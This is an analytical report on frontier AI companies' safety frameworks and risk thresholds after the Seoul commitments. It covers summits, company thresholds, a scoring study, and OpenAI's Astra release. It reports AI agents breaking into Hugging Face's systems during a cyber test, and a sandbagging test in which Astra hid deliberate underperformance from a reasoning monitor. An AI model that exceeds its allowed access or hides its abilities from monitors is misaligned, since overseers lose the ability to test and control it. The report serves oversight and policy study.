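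Koessler and colleagues recommend combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then use a model of how harm comes about to work out which capability would produce that much risk, and test for that capability. The risk estimates would inform its decisions but not determine them. This is a sensible compromise, but outsiders can check it only if the company publishes the model, because they can't tell from a capability threshold alone how much risk the company has agreed to accept.

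### An invented example

To illustrate the middle step with invented numbers, suppose ten criminal groups can attack a hospital network, and each has a 5% chance of trying in a given year. An attempt succeeds 1% of the time with existing tools and 3% of the time with a new model.

added yearly risk = groups × chance of trying × rise in success rate

= 10 × 0.05 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.01

The model adds 1 percentage point of yearly risk. (This is the expected number of extra successful attacks, which at such low rates is almost the same as the added chance of at least one.) If the company tolerates an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the added risk is ten times the limit. If each group had only a 0.5% chance of attempting an attack, the added risk would fall to 0.1 points, exactly at the limit, although the model and its test results hadn't changed.

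| Chance that a group tries | Added yearly risk | Against a tolerance of 0.1 points | Success rate at which a model reaches the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | Ten times over | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.1 points | Exactly on the line | 3% |

The last column turns the risk threshold into a capability threshold. With the same tolerance for risk, a company that believes attackers are eager should act once a model raises their success rate from 1% to 1.2%, while one that believes they are rarely interested can wait until the rate reaches 3%. A reader who saw only the two capability thresholds might conclude that the second company was more reckless, when it might only expect fewer attempts.

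The stricter threshold would also be almost impossible to test directly. An experimenter would need about 770 attempts with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% would take more than 40,000 attempts in each group. Nobody will run that many attempts on a mock hospital network, so a developer would have to test individual stages of the attack, where success is more common, and estimate the rest.

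The model triples the attackers' success rate in both cases, so a company that reported only this relative uplift would hide a tenfold difference in risk. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. A 5% increase in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks already kill many more people.

The calculation also leaves out severity. If a successful attack killed 100 people on average, an added risk of 1 percentage point would mean one more expected death a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using expected harm to set common limits for misuse. It divides cyber and biological risks into scenarios and uses indicators such as benchmark scores to estimate the harm that AI adds. For biology, one of the dangers that most concerns governments, it finds too little evidence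 to support a numerical estimate.

### Margins of safety and moving baselines

A company that is unsure of its estimates can leave a margin. Raman and colleagues recommend acting when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". They also suggest comparing the threshold with either the average of a range of estimates or its upper end. In the hospital example, if the best estimate of added risk is 0.05 points but the plausible range extends to 0.3, the model passes when the company uses the average but fails when it uses the upper end. The upper end is the better guide for an irreversible decision such as releasing weights.

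For some thresholds, Raman and colleagues would ignore safeguards, because users can often trick a model into answering or retrain it to remove its refusals. This conflicts with the Seoul approach, under which adequate mitigation can make a severe risk tolerable. Their case is strongest for downloadable models, which the developer can't withdraw. For these models, they suggest setting thresholds well below expert ability, perhaps halfway. For models on a company's own servers, ignoring safeguards would keep some useful products from the public for little gain.

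The baseline matters as much as the margin, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers use different baselines, including human performance. Raman and colleagues warn against using only existing models as the baseline, because it shifts with each new model. If ten successive models each raised the risk of the hospital attack by 0.09 points, each would stay under a tolerance of 0.1, but together they would add 0.9. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before any of these models existed, would reveal the total increase.

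Dividing a risk into smaller categories can have a similar effect. A company that allows 0.1 points for each of ten kinds of attack has accepted up to 1 point in total. American rocket launch regulators used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators later replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, leaving the total about the same. The Seoul signatories made no promise about the total, so a company can add categories without tightening the limit on any of them.

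These choices affect people who have no say in them. Raman and colleagues argue that industry shouldn't set risk tolerances alone, and cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide. Governments said in Seoul that they would start setting thresholds.

### The governments' own promise

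On 22 May 2024, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The signatories planned to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", according to the text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). They would work with companies, civil society and academics, and their "ambition" was to develop proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025.

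The plan would have supplied the definition of "severe" that the company commitments lack. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they wouldn't release a model, and countries would together decide where risks become severe. The press release also describes the countries as agreeing "to develop shared risk thresholds", which is firmer than the ambition in the statement itself. China took part in the discussions but did not sign the statement.

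Ministers gave two examples of abilities that could create severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. The weapons example specifies the actor and the harm, but not how much help counts as "meaningful". Cyberattacks are not among the examples, so a company worried about an attack on a hospital network would have to decide for itself whether that risk was severe.

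Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) published a draft of the Paris summit statement dated 30 January 2025, and reported that discussion of the promised thresholds was "entirely absent", as was any plan to develop them later. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, says that participating organisations presented emerging security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, away from the main event. France had widened the agenda to include innovation and economic opportunity.

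*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj et al., 2026) reports that 57 states endorsed the final Paris statement, which focused on sustainability, human rights and inclusivity. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The British government, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, complained that the statement didn't do enough about AI's effects on national security. In his speech, the American vice president urged more attention to AI's opportunities and warned that European regulation could impede innovation. Because their complaints were so different, the two governments were unlikely to agree on a common threshold.

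New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. Its declaration (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a section on "secure and trusted AI" that recognises the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". It contains no thresholds and no account of severe risks, and Singh and colleagues note that it doesn't include the word "safety". About ninety countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It probably won such broad support partly because it required so little.

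Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, also signed voluntary commitments in New Delhi. The two commitments, described in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), are to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Usage data could help with threat models if it showed how often people attempt misuse, but its stated purpose is to study jobs, skills and productivity. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that child safety, national security and loss of control were urgent topics in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

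India had reasons for changing the subject. Singh and colleagues argue that earlier summits mostly reflected the concerns of countries that build frontier models, while much of the world wanted to know who would control AI and whether it would share in the benefits. Shared thresholds needn't compete with those aims, and poorer countries may need such thresholds more than rich ones do. Raman and colleagues point out that damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic elsewhere. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

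## How companies have written their thresholds

Governments haven't produced the shared thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul, so the working definitions of an intolerable risk are the ones companies have written. Most of the twelve companies with a published safety framework worry about the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they disagree about what kind of attacker to assume, what to compare the model with and how much harm is too much.

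### Who published, and when

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Four other companies had one by the end of 2024, and most of the rest published theirs in the days around the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, and replaced it in August 2025.

| Publication | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, OpenAI |
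| February or March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Nothing as of December 2025 | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

The total had reached twelve by March 2025, and a later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* from that year lists no more. The companies that missed the deadline had made no visible progress by December. They include all three Chinese signatories and Mistral AI, the only signatory based in the European Union.

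Some companies may have a framework that the public can't read. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, companies give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish theirs. A company that gives its framework only to the AI Office could satisfy the European regulator and still break its Seoul commitment to publish.

### Five companies' wording

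The thresholds below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta published in 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

| Company and version | Risk areas | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Attacker assumed | Baseline for uplift | Severity |
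|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Gives significant help with known weapons; or replaces the rare experts needed for novel ones | None | Basic technical background (known weapons); well-funded team (novel weapons) | Best AI models of 2023 (novel weapons) | COVID-19 or worse (novel weapons) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | High: helps create known threats. Critical: enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the work unaided | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: develops zero-day attacks on many hardened systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a general goal | Biology: novice (High), expert (Critical). Cyber: none | Tools available in 2021 (biology, High) | Thousands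 dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | CBRN: few to moderate resources. Cyber: none | None in the threshold | No figure |
| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | Instruction good enough for reliable production and use of a CBRN weapon | Helps find new, valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | CBRN: non-expert. Cyber: moderately skilled | Publicly available research and tools | No figure |
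| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological, cyber | Spreads known medium-impact weapons to less skilled people, or high-impact ones to experts | Breaks into a well-protected company network unaided; exploits zero-days before defenders can patch them; enables fraud on a large scale | Biology: low to high skill. Cyber: mostly none | Whether the model "uniquely" enables the outcome | No figure |

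Most of the biological thresholds address the risk that someone with little training will make a known weapon with a model's help. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also have a threshold for skilled attackers who want to make something worse than a known weapon. Anthropic describes these attackers most fully, as a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace a type of specialist of which only a few hundred exist worldwide. This description covers the actor, the bottleneck in the attack and the help the model gives, which are three of the seven parts of a threat model.

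The baselines in the table would lead to different judgments of the same model. If people can already download a model that coaches novices through a difficult laboratory step, a new model that does it equally well adds nothing by Amazon's baseline. It adds a great deal by OpenAI's, which compares it with the tools of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI's fixed baseline is more cautious, but a company that uses it may have to restrict a model whose help people can already get elsewhere.

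The cyber thresholds are harder to compare because most describe what a model can do but not who the attacker is. A model used in the hospital network attack could reach one company's threshold but not another's, depending on the wording. If it did the criminal group's whole job against ordinary defences, it would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold. It might not reach Amazon's, which depends on finding new flaws, because the group could manage with published ones. Meta's threshold requires a target with excellent protection, which many hospitals don't have. Whether the model reached Google DeepMind's threshold would depend on whether shutting down one regional network counts as harm "at severe scale".

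That single attack would fall far below OpenAI's severity figure of thousands of deaths, even if it killed 100 people. A model that let one group attack hundreds of hospitals at once could come much closer. A company can therefore use a severity figure to decide which version of an attack to test, as well as to set a limit.

xAI has put a number on its safeguards instead. Under its August 2025 framework, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries before release. An outsider with access to the queries could check this in an afternoon. But the figure gives no idea of how much damage the answered queries could do, and a determined attacker will ask more than 20 times.

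### How one biological threshold changed

In May 2026, Anthropic broadened its threshold for novel weapons with a small change in wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, described the danger as weapons whose damage could go "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19. The current policy covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The revision also narrowed the threshold, which a model now reaches only if it substitutes for scarce human expertise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as the main scenario but worries about considering it alone, since a model might help in other ways. For instance, a model could make the work of a team's existing expert ten times faster, and it isn't clear that Anthropic would count this.

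The same blogger expects any leading developer to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. If he is right, the judgement of the people who apply a threshold predicts a company's behaviour better than the written threshold does. He concedes that companies need to be able to relax their rules when they have good evidence, but he would make this much harder when a release is pending.

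Even thresholds with numbers can change. Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns automated research and includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The company reworded it in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Offensive cyber as the hard case

Cyberattacks are common, many do limited damage, and attackers and defenders use the same skills. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are difficult to set and evaluate. OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with this difficulty in opposite ways.

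OpenAI tracks a danger in its Preparedness Framework if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or irreversible. It holds that cyber capabilities meet this test. A model that automates work now done by skilled people could let attackers operate on a much larger scale and upset the balance between attack and defence. At the Critical level, OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

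OpenAI had rated some earlier models High for cyber. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model called Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Since solutions to known flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

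Experts then tried the model on better-protected targets. Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The threshold requires such attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but these examples involve only a few. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have decided that this was close enough, which would be the safer mistake. Either way, outsiders can compare the findings with the threshold, which OpenAI wrote more than a year earlier.

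Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. In its February report, the company makes the general argument that concentrating on a few risks produces better safeguards than spreading its effort over many. It favours threats that are highly likely and highly damaging, that AI clearly makes more dangerous, and that historical experience makes believable. It also prioritises threats that offer little early warning, because a company has to prevent those in advance.

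Cyberattacks fit some of these criteria poorly. They have been frequent but haven't killed people on the scale of a pandemic, and smaller attacks would probably give some warning of larger ones. The policy also reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic leaves cyberattacks to other teams, including one that monitors how attackers use its models.

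Events in 2026 challenged this reasoning. In April, Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company had written for severe risks. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that cyber has no chapter or rating in the company's second risk report, yet accounts for more of the changes in it than any other subject. One of those changes was a higher rating for the risk of misaligned behaviour, after models acted against real targets on the internet during a government cyber test. The blogger thezvi understands the argument that cyber isn't catastrophic enough on its own but finds the omission "odd, even now".

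Anthropic sets cyber thresholds in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements. Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and its Transparency Hub also lists harmful manipulation. The framework sorts capabilities into tiers, which Anthropic uses in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range of the second tier for manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. In the card's separate chapter on cyber, the model shows the strongest overall cyber abilities of any that Anthropic has released.

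The Transparency Hub lists both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework under the Seoul Commitments. Together they cover cyber, and the Frontier Model Forum's statement about its members is true of Anthropic, a founding member, mainly because of the compliance framework. But Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its view of what best practice should be, and the compliance framework as a way to comply with the law. Anthropic therefore seems to treat cyber, which the policy leaves out, as a risk that matters more to regulators than to itself. That is hard to reconcile with its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal from June that includes offensive cyber operations among the catastrophic risks governments should regulate.

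OpenAI's approach fits the Seoul Commitments better, because a risk can be "severe" without threatening civilisation. Anthropic's narrow focus may well produce better work on biological weapons. But with a cyber threshold in its main policy, Anthropic would have had a rule to apply to Mythos Preview, and everyone else would have had a way to check the decision.

### Scoring the twelve frameworks

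The most detailed comparison of all twelve frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work at or with the research organisation SaferAI. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. For each of the 780 scores, they quote the relevant passages, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, so a company that disagrees can identify exactly where.

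Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, how risks lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
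| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, what the public learns | 20% | 75% |

Companies had their lowest median score on risk identification, the dimension closest to the duties in both international instruments. Under one of its three components, a company should classify the known risks that apply to its models. Companies put most of their effort into this component in their frameworks, and tend to work from predefined categories such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

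The weakest component is the search for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments to open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore a model without a list of expected dangers, and most companies scored near zero. OpenAI's account of Astra describes the kind of incident a fixed list can miss. Agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. There was no malicious user, whereas a team thinking about "cyber risk" will naturally picture a criminal giving the orders. OpenAI now plans for incidents both with and without a malicious user.

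Risk modelling, the third component, is essentially threat modelling. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve companies would still earn less than half the marks for risk identification as a whole.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, largely because the wording was vague. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company did this, standards could fall across the industry without any one company appearing reckless.

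Others have graded frameworks too. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators, and AI Lab Watch and SaferAI have published ratings. These assessments are broader or give less detail about each framework, and companies have a harder time acting on a low grade from them.

### Is aviation a fair standard?

The 65 criteria come from a risk management framework that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025. It combines emerging practice at AI companies with methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under the framework, a company first sets a risk threshold, then chooses key risk indicators to track the danger and key control indicators to track how well the safeguards work.

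In the hospital case, the risk indicator might be how often testers using the model cross a mock network unnoticed, and the control indicator might be the share of requests for such help that the safeguards block. The company would decide beforehand what blocking rate it would require if the testers' success rate reached a certain level. It would also have to use its model of the attack to show why that blocking rate keeps the remaining risk acceptable. If it couldn't achieve that rate, it would pause.

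One objection is that AI companies can't yet do this. Airlines and nuclear operators learned what to measure from decades of accidents and near misses, while the first AI safety framework is three years old. A low score might therefore reflect how new the science is rather than a company's carelessness, and pressure to produce numbers could lead to false precision.

Stelling and colleagues accept part of this, writing that low scores "may be natural" in such a young field. But they reply that the peer ceiling shows how much companies could improve immediately, since at least one company has already made each commitment it includes. They also argue that the AI industry can't safely learn from accidents as older industries did, because some harms may be irreversible, abilities can improve suddenly, and a capable model might hide what it can do from its testers.

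The reply works well for governance, where the peer ceiling is 75%. The immaturity of AI science does not prevent a company from appointing a senior risk officer or involving its internal auditors, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The reply works much less well for risk analysis, where the ceiling is only 28%. Nobody in the industry has shown how to do most of what those criteria require, and Stelling and colleagues themselves suggest that the necessary practices may still be under development. The objection therefore has considerable force when it comes to setting thresholds.

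There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. Campos helped to write both the standard and the study that applies it. Scoring involves judgement, and it measures whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. A company could raise its score with promises it doesn't keep, and would gain nothing for careful work it does in private. The gap between 34% and 18% probably reflects a real difference in how much companies have committed to on paper, but it doesn't measure how safe their models are.

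### What companies have rewritten

Several companies have replaced their frameworks since the Paris deadline. OpenAI did so in April 2025, xAI in August and Google DeepMind in September. Anthropic followed in February 2026 with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite, and had made four smaller revisions by July. The study dates from December 2025, so its highest score belongs to a policy that is no longer in force.

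Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had made commitments weaker or less specific, without a clear justification. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold shows how hard such changes are to judge. The February 2025 version included a criterion that the cost of a high-impact attack fall at least tenfold. The September version replaced this with additional "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the better measure in principle, but a tester could at least try to measure a tenfold fall in cost.

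Anthropic's rewrite would probably score higher on some criteria and lower on others. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain how it chose its threat models, what evidence it has and how much risk remains. Its policy also includes a record of changes, which Stelling and colleagues consider necessary for telling whether a revision strengthens or weakens the policy. But Anthropic no longer lists the exact safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid.

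In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance. It argued that prespecified tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached a threshold. This is candid and probably correct about the state of the science, but it means the policy leaves out the seventh part of a threat model, a test result agreed beforehand as a warning.

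### How many meet the Seoul requests

Four of the five companies compared above (Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta) have given usable examples of an intolerable risk. Each describes at least one situation clearly enough for an outside expert to imagine a test for it, although among misuse risks, Anthropic's main policy does so only for weapons. Google DeepMind's description is not clear enough, because so much depends on what the company means by "severe scale".

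Companies are asked to explain how they chose which dangers to track and why they set each threshold where they did. They have mostly answered the first part, which is easier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published criteria for deciding which dangers to track, but neither explains the level of its threshold. OpenAI doesn't show why it sets the threshold at help for a novice rather than for a trained biologist, and Anthropic doesn't derive its comparison with COVID-19 from any stated limit on risk. A full explanation would start from a stated tolerance, as the invented hospital calculation did. None of the twelve companies reached even 25% for defining its tolerance, so probably none fully meets this request.

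The difficulty is partly that the estimates are poor, and legal risk may add to it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. A precise threshold is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies reason both to publish their frameworks and to keep them imprecise.

Anthropic already has some of the missing numbers. It says in its February report that it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage, multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, when deciding which threats to prioritise. Publishing those estimates, with wide margins of error and without details that would help an attacker, would do more to explain the company's thresholds than revising their wording again.

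## What happens when a model reaches a threshold

Under the Seoul Commitments, a company should not develop or deploy a model if it can't keep a severe risk below the threshold the company has set. Two events in 2026 tested that pledge. OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached the highest cyber level in its Preparedness Framework, and released the model two days later with stronger safeguards. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do.

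### Four weeks from warning to release

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical cyber level when it can attack many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI should then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had specified none when it published the framework in April 2025, as the online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

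On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its model Astra might be Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting its safety framework.

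OpenAI had also slowed down because of the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while smaller ones went ahead.

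OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August after putting new security requirements in place. It declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

### How strong the evidence was

In the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the protections in a version of the browser that lacked some of the public release's defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. The attack on the operating system took no more than 12 hours.

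An outside security lab, Irregular, got a less clear result. Astra solved 86 of the lab's 226 challenges, which involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. One of the flaws would let someone without a login read and change data in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

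OpenAI applied the Critical label even though it could have cited Irregular's findings as a reason not to. This is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

The OpenAI system card also outlines a threat model with three catastrophic scenarios: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs, and it considers both small groups and well-funded ones. The attack on a hospital network would probably fall under the infrastructure scenario. The outline is more useful than the label "cyber risk", but it gives no likelihood for any scenario.

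### Safeguards during development and at release

During development, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, isolated the systems it ran on and monitored everything the model did with tools. If the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

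For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and added automated checks that can block an answer. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI itself found some jailbreaks that produced help with attack code, and it added protections against them.

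Access matters even more than refusals. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of an ordinary user's requests to write a demonstration attack and 92% of those from a user in Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Defenders need these demonstrations to decide which flaws to repair first, but an attacker who steals a vetted account or passes the vetting gets most of this ability too. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model.

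OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day Astra was released, admits that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test described in the system card, researchers told each model to do badly on purpose and hide it. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught nearly all cases with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this without being told to. That would undermine thresholds as well as safeguards, because a company could mistake deliberate failure for a lack of ability.

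### Whether OpenAI kept the pledge

The release fits the wording of the Seoul Commitments because OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company's leaders made the decision on the recommendation of an internal safety group.

Outsiders can't check that judgement. Under OpenAI's framework, staff must decide how effective each safeguard needs to be. The company published the 91.5% refusal rate but not the rate it had required, so readers can't tell whether Astra passed comfortably, passed narrowly or passed because OpenAI chose the standard afterwards.

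It is more doubtful that OpenAI followed its framework on development. The framework calls for a halt, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced on 7 August were the missing Critical standard, and that it paused everything that did not meet them. But then it would have written the standard only when it needed one, which a commitment made in advance is supposed to prevent.

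The Seoul Commitments are more permissive than OpenAI's own rule because they let development continue whenever the remaining risk stays below the threshold. A partial pause can therefore satisfy them but not OpenAI's framework. The pause delayed OpenAI's work and cost it money, and the company has since argued for stricter rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes requiring developers to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still writing its framework for these safety cases at the time.

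### Anthropic drops the promise to act alone

Anthropic changed its commitment before any of its models made the change necessary. In its earlier policy, it promised safeguards that would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separated what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps that separation, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

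The difference between Anthropic's industry recommendations and its own plans is largest for the most dangerous weapons. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation but doesn't guarantee it. For novel weapons, it recommends protections that make even well-funded attackers unlikely to jailbreak or steal a model. That would probably require security able to withstand most hacking operations by leading states. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats, but it does not state in the plan that it expects to meet the recommendation.

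Under an appendix on competitors, some stricter commitments apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are following its recommendations. These commitments are meant to keep Anthropic following the recommendations too.

OpenAI also has a clause about competitors, which lets it relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must then say so publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. If OpenAI is unsure what rivals are doing, it keeps its stricter standard, whereas Anthropic would follow its less demanding plan under the same uncertainty. OpenAI did not rely on this clause to release Astra and justified the release by the safeguards instead.

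Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others trained and released models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

### Risk Reports in place of a fixed limit

Anthropic's new Risk Reports assess the company's models and safeguards together. For each danger, the company estimates the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers, and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second estimate matters because a company can look harmless compared with other developers even when the industry as a whole is dangerous.

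The February 2026 report, which focused mainly on the model Claude Opus 4.6, gave these ratings for chemical and biological misuse:

| Danger | Attacker | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel weapons | Moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

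Anthropic based the rating for novel weapons on its judgement that the model couldn't yet help a well-resourced team make one, or give a novice enough help to make one. The rating for known weapons depends more on safeguards, since the model already contained a lot of knowledge about biology and chemistry.

The August report again covers chemical and biological weapons. For novel weapons, it uses the narrower threat model from the May revision, in which the danger is an AI model that replaces scarce human experts. The blogger thezvi, who reviewed the report, points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request an external review but had not done so. He also found the report more candid than he expected, with several alarming disclosures that the company didn't have to make.

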